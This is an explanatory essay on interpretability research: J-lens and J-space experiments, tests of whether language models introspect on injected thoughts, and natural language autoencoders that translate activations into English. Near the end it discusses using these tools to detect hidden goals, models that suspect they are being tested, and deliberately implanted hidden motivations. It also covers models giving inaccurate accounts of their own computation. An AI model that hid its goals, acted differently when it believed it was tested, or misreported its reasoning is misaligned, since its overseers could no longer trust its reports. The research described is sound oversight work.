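| *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* | Llama 3 70B, from 2024, and 66 other open models | Descriptions with worked examples | Activations |

Differences between models can't fully explain the results, because two of the studies used Llama 3 70B and came to nearly opposite conclusions about it. Shani and colleagues found correlations of about .15 with typicality in its input table, and between −.11 and .05 at the layer with the best category boundaries. The study that used descriptions found a median correlation of .817 with people's ratings of features such as speed. Typicality and speed differ, but both require a model to represent degrees within a category, which Llama 3 70B can evidently do when given a description and examples.

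The methods of scoring categories differ too. In the study with descriptions, the researchers averaged the activations of the objects in each human category, then assigned each object to the closest average. K-means groups objects by their activations without using human categories. Suppose a model's activations separate objects strongly by size and only weakly by whether they are alive. K-means would probably divide the objects by size, but the method with human categories could still tell animals from furniture. A high score from that method shows that human categories are present in the activations, but other categories could be more prominent.

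Comparing vectors by cosine similarity can create a further difference. The activations in a transformer tend to point in similar directions, so even unrelated words can look alike. Schiekiera and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting the average vector before comparing words. Shani and colleagues' formula for typicality doesn't include this step, and the omission may have hidden some of the differences between a robin and a penguin.

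None of the studies in the table tested a frontier model released in 2026. Outside researchers can't repeat the internal measurements on closed models, but they can ask those models about similarity. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (October 2026) shows multimodal models three pictures and asks for the odd one out, either immediately or after step-by-step reasoning. Schiekiera and colleagues propose using forced choice in a similar way to estimate a closed model's internal similarities. But they have checked this method only on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and the match between choices and internal similarities could be better or worse in much larger models.

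## Whether models report their own representations accurately

In the odd-one-out tests, a model answers questions about objects. If a user then asks how the model decided, its answer is a self-report. Lindsey and colleagues compared one self-report with the computation it described. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59 and used the same method as in the Dallas example to trace how it got the answer.

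The model uses two routes in parallel. On one, it adds approximate values and gets roughly 92. On the other, it uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer must end in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model gets the right answer even though its estimate is slightly off.

But if someone asks Claude how it got 95, it says that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as taught in school. This is partly right, because one of the routes does handle the last digits separately. However, the explanation omits the rough estimate and includes a carrying step that the traced computation lacks.

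The researchers traced these steps in the replacement model. Šekrst and Geld point out that a replacement counts as faithful if its outputs match the original's, and two different ways of adding could produce the same outputs. However, other groups have found unfamiliar methods of arithmetic in other models. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and they propose that the models add by manipulating it. The company Goodfire, in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, describes an addition mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B that uses circular representations.

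Adding on a circle needs no carrying. Suppose the ten digits are spaced 36 degrees apart around a circle. Then 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. The two angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, and the digit at 180 degrees is 5.

Claude's explanation probably comes from the many texts in which people explain how to add. A model can predict those texts well even if the explanations don't match its own method, so it can learn to add one way and explain addition another way. *Roughly 92* and *ends in 5* are both easy to understand, so the mismatch isn't evidence of non-human categories.

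### The Jacobian lens

Models might be able to report some of their internal states accurately but not others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues for this view with experiments on Claude, mostly Sonnet 4.5. The researchers used a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to look for patterns in the activations that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, immediately or later.

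1. Take an activation at layer ℓ and position *t*, and calculate how a tiny change in each of its entries would change the model's top vector at that position and at each later one. The result is a table of rates of change, called a Jacobian.
2. Average these tables over many positions and 1,000 varied prompts. This gives one table per layer, *J*_ℓ.
3. Multiply an activation by *J*_ℓ to estimate its usual effect on the top vector. Then turn the result into a score for every token with *W*, the same table that the model uses at its last step.

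In symbols:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts and positions, with t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies just before its last step. An activation's effect in a single prompt depends on what that prompt is about, so averaging over unrelated prompts leaves the activation's general tendency to bring up a word.

For example, suppose activations have two entries and the vocabulary has two words, "spider" and "table", whose rows in *W* are (0, 1) and (1, 0). On average, raising the first entry of an activation by 1 raises the second entry of the top vector by 2, and raising the second entry by 1 raises the first entry of the top vector by 1. The researchers want to read the activation (3, 1). For simplicity, the example leaves out the rescaling.

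| Method | Vector multiplied by *W* | Score for "spider" | Score for "table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply *W* directly | (3, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| Apply *J*_ℓ first | (1, 6) | 6 | 1 |

The logit lens, an older method, applies *W* directly. It assumes that the model uses the entries of its internal vectors in the same way in every layer, which is roughly true of the last few layers but not of earlier ones. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer published on Hugging Face, compares the two methods on a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26 of 34. With the J-lens, "Spiders" is the top word in layers 22 to 24, before words like "legs" and "claws" replace it.

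The J-lens gives each token its own direction in the activations, called a J-lens vector. In the small example, the J-lens vector for "spider" is (2, 0), because the score for "spider" is the first entry of the activation multiplied by 2. A real vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has entries, so combining enough J-lens vectors could produce any activation. The researchers therefore define J-space as the set of activations that can be made by adding together a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative coefficients. They chose 25 because, in the middle layers, adding J-lens vectors beyond that number typically improved the reconstruction of an activation less than adding random directions did.

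An activation's J-space component is the point in J-space closest to it. Whatever remains is its non-J-space component.

### Swapping soccer for rugby

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. "Soccer" was prominent in the J-lens just before the model answered "Soccer". They then reran the prompt, but at every position they removed the part of the activation along the J-lens vector for "Soccer" and added an equal amount along the vector for "Rugby". The model now answered "Rugby".

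The swap shows that the answer depends on the J-lens vectors. To use a comparison from Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the J-lens might otherwise have been like a scoreboard, which displays the state of a game but doesn't affect it. However, the J-lens reading comes from the position just before the answer, so it doesn't show that the model had settled on soccer earlier, when it was supposed to be thinking of a sport.

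To test whether other directions would have worked equally well, the researchers built a vector for each concept without using the J-lens. They recorded the model's activation after the request "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into its J-space component and the remainder, and repeated the swap with each part across categories such as animals and countries. They counted a swap as successful if the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs.

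| What the researchers swapped | Median share of the concept vector's variance | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | not applicable | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 6–7% | 59% |
| Rest of the concept vector | about 93% | 5% |

The researchers scaled all the interventions to the same size, so the low success rate of the rest of the vector, 5%, wasn't due to a weaker intervention. Even those few successes depended on J-space. The rate fell to zero when the researchers kept the relevant J-space contents at their original values throughout the model.

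The J-lens selects directions by their average effect on a model's output, so as expected, they affect what the model reports. More surprisingly, the model also uses them for reasoning that it doesn't write out. For example, to complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction inside the model, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

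The researchers repeated the test on 90 prompts that needed an unstated intermediate step, again with vectors built without the J-lens. Swapping the J-space component changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest of the vector did so in 28% of trials, but this fell to 6% when they kept the concept's J-space contents fixed.

J-space nevertheless explains little of the variance in the model's activations. In the layers the researchers measured, it never explained more than 10% of that variance beyond what random directions explained. *J-Space* warns against reading this as 10% of the model's dimensions or information. Variance measures how widely activations spread out, and a small variation can have a large effect on the output.

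### Information a model uses without naming it

A model can use a category without having the word for it in J-space. The researchers gave Claude a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, it answered "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the J-lens readings of the passage. When they asked instead which part of speech would come next, it answered "adjective", and words related to adjectives appeared at three positions in the same passage. They found a similar difference for the past tense.

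An experiment shows that Claude can use information about line length without J-space. Claude had to continue text with line breaks at a regular width, and it kept track of the number of characters with almost no numbers in J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there and Claude gave an answer such as 46. When they replaced the forties in J-space with sixties, the reported length changed to 65, but Claude still broke its lines in the same places.

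The intervention changed what the model said about the line without changing the count it used for writing. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in J-space while Claude worked with a Spanish passage produced the same split. Claude then named French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

These results support the sceptic's claim that a model's words reveal only part of what it uses. They don't suggest that the rest is beyond human concepts, since *adjective*, *past tense* and *46 characters* are all familiar categories. The researchers also found that most of the features identified by a sparse autoencoder lay outside J-space, and that these mainly concerned low-level grammar and bookkeeping.

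A similar split could explain why Claude describes its addition incorrectly. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens shows the intermediate results 21 and 42 before the answer, 49. The model may be able to report the result of each step but not how it computed that result. This is speculative, because the addition example comes from an older model and the J-lens experiments didn't ask Claude to explain its method.

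### What the J-lens can't find

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can name only concepts with single-token names. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and a person has to realize that they belong together. The researchers have a preliminary method for longer phrases, but it still requires a phrase. If a model had a category of the kind Pierucci and colleagues describe, one that no human concept adequately captures, the category would have no J-lens vector of its own. It might appear as several loosely related words or not at all.

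At some positions, the researchers cannot make sense of the J-lens's highest-ranked words. They give three possible reasons: noise from the averaging, concepts without single-token names, and real content that they fail to recognize. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise. There may be nothing to report there, or the average effect on the top layer's vector may be a poor guide to such early layers.

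The J-lens also doesn't show how concepts relate to each other. If it shows "spider", "legs" and "eight", they could belong to the thought that spiders have eight legs or to a question about whether they do.

All this limits what the experiments can show about how verbal a model's reasoning is. The researchers suggest that J-space may consist of words because a language model can only produce words, and they predict that image-generating models could develop a visual part. But a method that detects only words would find a verbal J-space even if the model also reasoned with something else.

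### Injected thoughts

A model could also learn to talk convincingly about its internal states from human writing, without any access to those states. To rule this out, the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed models' activations and asked them what they noticed. He counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

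1. **Accuracy.** The report is correct.
2. **Grounding.** If the internal state were different, the report would change accordingly.
3. **Internality.** The model doesn't infer the state from text it has already written.
4. **Metacognitive representation.** The model internally represents the fact that it is in that state, rather than just turning the state into words.

A model that calls itself a transformer is correct, but if it only learned the phrase in training, the report isn't grounded in its internal state. Testing whether a model recognizes its own state is harder. Suppose researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It might start with "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then continue with "love" because that word is now the most likely. The answer is accurate and depends on the model's internal state, but the model need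 not have recognized anything about that state.

Lindsey asked whether the model detected an injected thought, because a tendency to produce "love" wouldn't by itself lead it to answer "yes". In one trial, he took the activations for a text in capital letters, subtracted those for a matching control text, and added the difference to the activations of Claude Opus 4.1. The model reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It did so at the start of its answer, before the injection could have influenced any text the model could read.

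Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did this in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. Without an injection, the standard Claude models made no false reports in 100 trials. A model with a 3% rate of false reports would have only about a 5% chance of making none in 100 trials, so 20% is well above what false reports could explain. But even the best models missed most injections. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and says that he didn't demonstrate metacognitive representation directly. The models may have invented their further descriptions, such as calling the thought "overly intense".

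The J-space researchers ran a version of this test in which they began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought. With no injection, the most likely word for the thought was "elephant". When they injected the J-lens vector for "lightning" while the model was processing the question, it reported lightning. Across 100 concepts, the model named the injected concept in most trials. Injecting the part of a concept's vector outside J-space rarely produced a correct report, even at several times the strength.

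In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) replicated the detection of injected thoughts in large open models. They found that a model can detect that something is wrong even when it can't reliably say what. Its wrong answers tended to be common words for concrete things. "Elephant" is such a word, so a specific, confident report may show only that the model detected something unusual.

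*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) gives some evidence that models can also report where a change was injected. The researchers kept the visible text the same and varied the position of the injection, which the model had to report. They identified internal components that influence whether the model reports an injection, and others that influence which position it reports.

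### Detecting an injection or just something unusual

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in Lindsey's experiment the injected trials were also the only unusual ones. A model that detected anything out of the ordinary would do just as well as one that detected changes to its activations. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept but did not change its activations.

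Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they had to choose between "injection" and "no injection", but they frequently labelled the gaslight trials as injections. Neither answer fits those trials well, and "injection" may be the better one, so the researchers added a third option for manipulation through the prompt. Llama then performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen tended to report no manipulation. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the original result and failed the three-option version.

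Singh and colleagues don't conclude that these models lack introspection, and they think training could probably teach a model to tell the cases apart. They couldn't run the test on the Claude models in Lindsey's study because people outside Anthropic can't change those models' activations.

### Why access to internal states isn't enough

Researchers often look for *privileged access*, meaning that a model's report depends on its internal states in a way that someone with only the input couldn't match. Singh and colleagues found that some experiments don't show this. In one by Ji-An and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B received sentences with labels calculated from its own activations, then labeled new sentences. Simple classifiers that received only the vectors from the model's input table did equally well or better, so the model's success doesn't show that it used privileged access. The labels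 mostly followed properties of the sentences, such as whether they described something unethical. When the researchers made the labels arbitrary, the model did little better than it would have by always giving the most common label.

Injection experiments avoid this problem because the change isn't in the input. However, Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection, since a transformer computes everything it writes from its activations. For example, when a model labels a film review as negative, the label depends on an internal representation of the review's tone, and changing that representation could change the label. Nobody would call this introspection. So a model may not be introspecting even when its report depends on an internal state.

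Singh and colleagues' stricter requirement is similar to Lindsey's fourth criterion. The model must have a representation of another of its representations, and must use it to produce the report. Accurate reports can't establish that a model does this. For example, a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is unusually large could detect many injections without monitoring anything else about the model. They think researchers will have to find the mechanism behind the reports.

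This is a serious objection to claims that models are self-aware, but it matters less for whether their words show which categories they use. Drivers can rely on a fuel gauge even though it doesn't represent its own workings. Similarly, if a model's ordinary processing reliably led it to name the categories it was using, its reports would be useful whether or not they counted as introspection. The failures in the gaslight test matter more here because they show that the reports can be wrong about the cause of an unusual state.

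### Asking for a number

Developers sometimes ask models to rate their own states, for instance in assessments of a model's welfare. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested such ratings in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every turn, they asked the model to rate separately, from 0 to 9, how happy, interested, focused and impulsive it was. They kept the questions and ratings out of the conversation.

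The researchers compared the ratings with probes for the same four states. To check the probes, they changed the activations along each probe's direction and had another model judge whether the replies sounded, for example, happier. The judge chose the intended reply more often than chance for every model and state. They then used the probes during the model's last reply before the question and at the start of its answer.

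| | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in rating per standard deviation of the probe, for the four states | 0.02–0.11 standard deviations | 0.09–0.33 standard deviations |
| Combinations of model and state with a significant positive link | 13 of 32 | 19 of 32 |
| Variation in ratings explained in those combinations | 2.0% | 13.6% |

Asking the model about its state changed that state, shifting the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the start of the model's next ordinary reply. A question about the length of the last reply caused an equally large shift, so the effect didn't depend on asking about feelings.

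The ratings depend on internal states. When Martorell and Bianchi changed the activations along a probe's direction, the rating for that state moved as expected in 25 of 32 cases. But a rating was linked more strongly to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 cases, close to the 8 expected from picking one of the four probes at random. A more sensitive comparison found that ratings were linked to their own probe somewhat more than chance would predict, though. These reports are therefore partly grounded in Lindsey's sense, but they are not accurate about the particular state the model was asked about.

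Larger models weren't better at rating the state they were in before the question. All of the models were far smaller than current frontier systems, though, and had to answer without reasoning first. The probes may measure the emotional tone of a reply rather than a separate internal state. Even if they do, a rating that barely tracks the tone of the model's last reply isn't a good measure of what happens inside the model.

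*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tests whether models can report what they know about language when researchers ask them, with no extra training, and reaches a negative conclusion.

### People misreport themselves too

People often invent explanations for their own behaviour, according to a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which Singh and colleagues cite. The sceptic might expect people to do better than models, since they have long experience of their own minds. But in one study in the review, shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row strongly preferred the pair on the far right. None of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

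Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behavior by applying a general theory of why anyone would act that way. If so, an outsider with the same theory should give much the same explanation, and in several studies outsiders did. Singh and colleagues used classifiers to apply the same test to language models. If something without access to a model's internal states can match its self-report, the report isn't evidence of such access. Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 looks like a similar case, because most people would give the same explanation for anyone who had added those numbers.

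People can even explain choices they never made. In a 2005 study of *choice blindness*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the researchers secretly handed participants the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most of the time, the participants didn't notice the switch. Some justified their choice with details that only the rejected face had.

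Lindsey ran a similar test on Claude. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's own reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model answered that it was an accident. But when he also added a pattern for "bread" to its activations before the inserted reply, it answered that the word was intentional. So the model's answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, and changing that state could lead it to claim a choice it hadn't made. Because "bread" was far more conspicuous than a change between two faces, the test doesn't show that Claude is better than people at spotting a switch.

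People's mistakes about themselves weaken the sceptical argument's link between shared biology and reliable words. The shoppers had the same kind of brain as the psychologists who questioned them, but still explained their choices wrongly. The psychologists learned what had influenced the choices by varying the situation and watching what people did, much as researchers intervene on a model. The shoppers' mistake was no reason to doubt that they knew what stockings were, and Claude's wrong account of how it adds is likewise no reason to doubt that it has the category *ends in 5*.

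## How much of an internal state can be translated into English

A model's account of its own processing can be wrong, so researchers at Anthropic have tried to translate activations into English without relying on that account. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a pair of models called a natural language autoencoder (NLA). One model describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried a good deal of information about it.

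### From an activation to a description and back

1. The researchers take an activation *h* from the target model, the model they want to study, and scale it to a length of 1.
2. The verbalizer, a copy of the target model, receives a request to describe a vector. In place of one token's vector in that request, the researchers insert *h*, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.
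3. The reconstructor, a second copy that keeps only the layers up to the one *h* came from, reads this description. The researchers take its activation at the last token, multiply it by a learned table of numbers and add a learned vector. The result, ĥ, is an estimate of *h*.

Training tries to make the estimates as close as possible to the originals, by lowering the loss

L = average of |h − ĥ|²

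Training couldn't start from plain copies of the target model, because the verbalizer had never received an internal activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense when given one. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarize what a language model would need to keep track of to predict the next token. For a passage about Korean history that breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos", Claude noted the formal style and the need to complete the word "Joseon". They then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Claude saw only the text, so its summaries were guesses about what the activations represent.

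In the second stage of training, which uses no summaries, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to reconstruct activations more accurately from the descriptions.

Nothing in the loss requires the descriptions to be readable, and the two models could develop a private code. In early experiments without the first stage, some runs ended in garbled text even though the reconstructions improved. As Šekrst and Geld explain, the researchers also add a penalty for moving away from the writing style learned in the first stage. For each token it is proportional to

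Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

where *q*_i is the probability that the verbalizer gave to token *i* after the first stage and *p*_i is the probability it gives now. If two words started at .5 each, a shift to .6 and .4 gives a value of only 0.02, while a shift to .9 and .1 gives 0.37. The penalty keeps the descriptions close to ordinary English, but it doesn't depend on whether they are true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions contained a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information they relied on did not depend on the exact wording.

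### The fraction of variance explained

The researchers score an NLA by comparing its errors with those of a system that ignores the input and always guesses the average activation, h̄:

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

FVE stands for fraction of variance explained. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the NLA does no better than guessing the average. Here is an example with two activations, whose average is (0.5, 0.5).

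| Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The FVE is 1 − 0.20/0.50, or 0.6, although the NLA rebuilt one activation perfectly and the other badly. The score is an average over many activations, so it can hide large differences in how well the NLA rebuilds each one.

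Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The first stage of training typically gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6–0.8. Each NLA covers only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through its model, so the scores don't apply to the model as a whole. The choice of layer can matter considerably. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing studied versions of the open model Qwen3-8B that keep a secret word. For some words, an NLA trained on layer 24 revealed the secret more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer.

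### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions are related to what the model does next. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other. This gave them a direction, Δ, which they added to the model's activation at the line break:

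h → h + α|h| Δ/|Δ|

The number α sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house" instead. The intervention succeeded about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as one that included a note about its own humour.

The test shows that the description contained information the model used to choose its rhyme. A success rate of one half is modest, but a failure doesn't necessarily mean the description was wrong. The plan might matter more at another layer, or the reconstruction might be too rough. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding a direction, changed nothing in Opus 4.6. It consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, where the researchers used an NLA at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located rhyme planning.

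The edited description contained the words "mouse" and "house", so the change might simply have made those words more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but included a line of code in the system prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even one. They then edited the NLA's descriptions to say that even numbers are penalized, and used the difference between the original and edited versions to change the model's activation. This produced odd answers more often than changing the activation in a random direction did, even though the edit only replaced "reward" with "penalty". But the model's choice between odd and even depended on small details of the prompt, and the result didn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

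### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation without being true. They imagine an NLA writing that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words might already be enough for the reconstructor to identify the state. If so, someone could replace the second part with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only as much as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

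They reply to the rhyme test that "mouse" leads the reconstructor to a different activation than "rabbit" does, which again shows only that the word identifies a state. To learn that the state affects the rhyme, the researchers had to change the model's activation and read the poem. This intervention, rather than the reconstruction score, tested the description. The reply seems right, but the result of the rhyme test still stands. The objection applies to claims that nobody has tested by intervention, which include most claims in an NLA's descriptions. The rabbit description also quoted a line about "wearing my white jacket" that appeared nowhere in the prompt.

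Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the reconstructor responds to whether claims are true. They deleted individual claims about the input text from descriptions, and deleting true ones hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But false claims on a related topic also helped more than false claims on an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld think one would expect these results if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the right topic, since true claims are usually the closest.

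In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested the distinction on an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. For 40 conversations, he used the reconstructor to compare an activation's own description with descriptions of activations from eight other conversations. Its own description was closer to the activation in all 320 comparisons. He then had another model write altered versions of the description that changed a single claim, for instance replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original was closer than the altered versions only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. This figure comes from 35 conversations and has a 95% interval of 47% to 73%, so it could be due to chance.

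| Change to the description | Average increase in the reconstruction's error |
|---|---|
| One claim made false | 0.06 degrees |
| Light paraphrase with the same meaning | 1.78 degrees |
| Description from another conversation | 23.86 degrees |

A true description in different words therefore disturbed the reconstruction more than a false one in nearly the same words. But Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's original descriptions were true. NLA descriptions contain many false claims, so some comparisons may have been between two false statements, which would push the result towards 50%. The comparisons also covered only claims about the content of the conversation, not claims about what the model was planning or intending.

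### Starting from false descriptions

The first stage of training depends on Claude's guesses. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) tested the effect of bad guesses by training two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B. Claude wrote its best guesses for one, as usual, but was told to make every statement false for the other. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

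Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of each NLA's claims were plausible, meaning true of the text. Zhang and Turner avoid the word "true" because nobody knows which claims are true of the model's computation.

| First descriptions | Plausible claims after the first stage | Plausible claims at the end | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

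The two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, though one's descriptions contained about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other's. Training for reconstruction also made the ordinary NLA's descriptions less truthful. So an NLA can reach an FVE of about 0.7 even when its descriptions are almost entirely wrong.

Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations. A few true details may provide most of the information the reconstructor uses. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it invented everything else, and an NLA that started from only the last paragraph of Claude's summaries, which describes the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. Alternatively, the false claims may follow a pattern that the reconstructor can learn, for example because they are on roughly the right topic.

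Another of their experiments gives some support to the second explanation. They added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to all of Claude's summaries. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence from the descriptions within the first 100 of its 780 steps, presumably because it was the same every time and took up space. It didn't remove the false claims, so they may have helped the reconstructor.

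These results come from a small, older model and a small set of training texts. Zhang and Turner report that Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 makes true claims much more often, with the text supporting 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about particular people or things, and 24% of those about details. But its FVE is only 0.61, lower than that of either of Zhang and Turner's own NLAs.

### Reading for themes

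*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, acknowledges that the descriptions can be wrong and sometimes invent details. It was published in May 2026, before Šekrst and Geld made their objection. Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for themes instead of relying on single claims, and try to confirm what they find by other methods. They also give more weight to a claim that recurs at several nearby tokens, because such claims are more often true.

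For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English message. The message mentioned vodka, but the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated response, and then found such examples. They used the descriptions only to decide where to look, so the descriptions' accuracy in other respects hardly mattered.

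Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works less well where it is most needed. Developers would most like to use NLAs to detect hidden goals, or a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested, and there may be no independent way to check the descriptions in those cases. In one safety test, a description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Such descriptions became less common or stayed equally common when researchers made the tests more realistic. But the same would happen if the model's state represented only that the prompt looked artificial, without any belief about being tested.

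Researchers can create a case with a known answer by deliberately giving a model a hidden motivation. Anthropic reports that an automated investigator, without access to the training data used to implant such a motivation, uncovered it in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and less than 3% without one. The success rate was low, but the NLA's descriptions evidently contained some information that other tools had not provided.

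Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions can help a model answer questions about a text. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of an essay's writer, the age group of a blogger and the period of a book. For almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. So the activations contained some information that an NLA could put into English but that the model did not use when it answered from the text. They also reduced the number of false claims in the descriptions by rewarding true ones during a short final stage of training. When they rewarded true claims throughout a longer training run, the descriptions became vague and hedged.

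### Why J-space's share is so much smaller

J-space explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions did, while an NLA's English descriptions explain 60–80%. These figures are compatible because they measure different things. The J-space figure measures how much of an activation lies along directions that tend to bring up particular words. The NLA figure measures how well a trained model can predict the whole activation from an English description, which can also cover things the target model isn't about to mention.

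For example, suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 if the text is about a spider and −1 if it is about an ant. The second is 3 if the text is in the past tense and −3 if it is in the present. All four combinations are equally common, so the entries have variances of 1 and 9. If only the first lies in J-space, J-space accounts for 10% of the variance. But "a text about a spider, in the past tense" is enough to rebuild both entries, so an NLA that wrote such descriptions could have an FVE of 1.

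The difference between the two figures therefore shouldn't be taken as a measure of what models know but can't report. The J-space experiments also mostly used a different model, and several layers instead of one.

### What the percentages don't measure

The 20–40% of variance that NLAs miss doesn't show how much of a model's internal state English can't express, because FVE was still rising with more training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it grew roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount. This can't continue forever, since FVE can't exceed 1, but nobody knows where it would stop.

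The descriptions are also short, at under 500 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 500 tokens can carry at most about 8,300 bits, and readable English carries far fewer. The activation in the earlier example could hold 65,536 bits, so a short description may well have to omit information that a longer one could include. The reconstructor can make mistakes even when the description is complete.

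Some information may be missing from a description because including it doesn't improve the score enough. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, as training continued, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's historical period and the methods the model might be using to solve maths problems, while the reconstructions kept improving. The verbalizer had been able to express this information earlier in training, so a lack of English words can't explain why it was later missing.

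A small share of the variance can also matter a great deal, as with J-space. In the example with the spider and the ant, a description that gave only the tense would have an FVE of 0.9. But if someone asked how many legs the animal has, the model would need the missing information to answer. The missing 20–40% could therefore contain little that the model uses, or some of what matters most.

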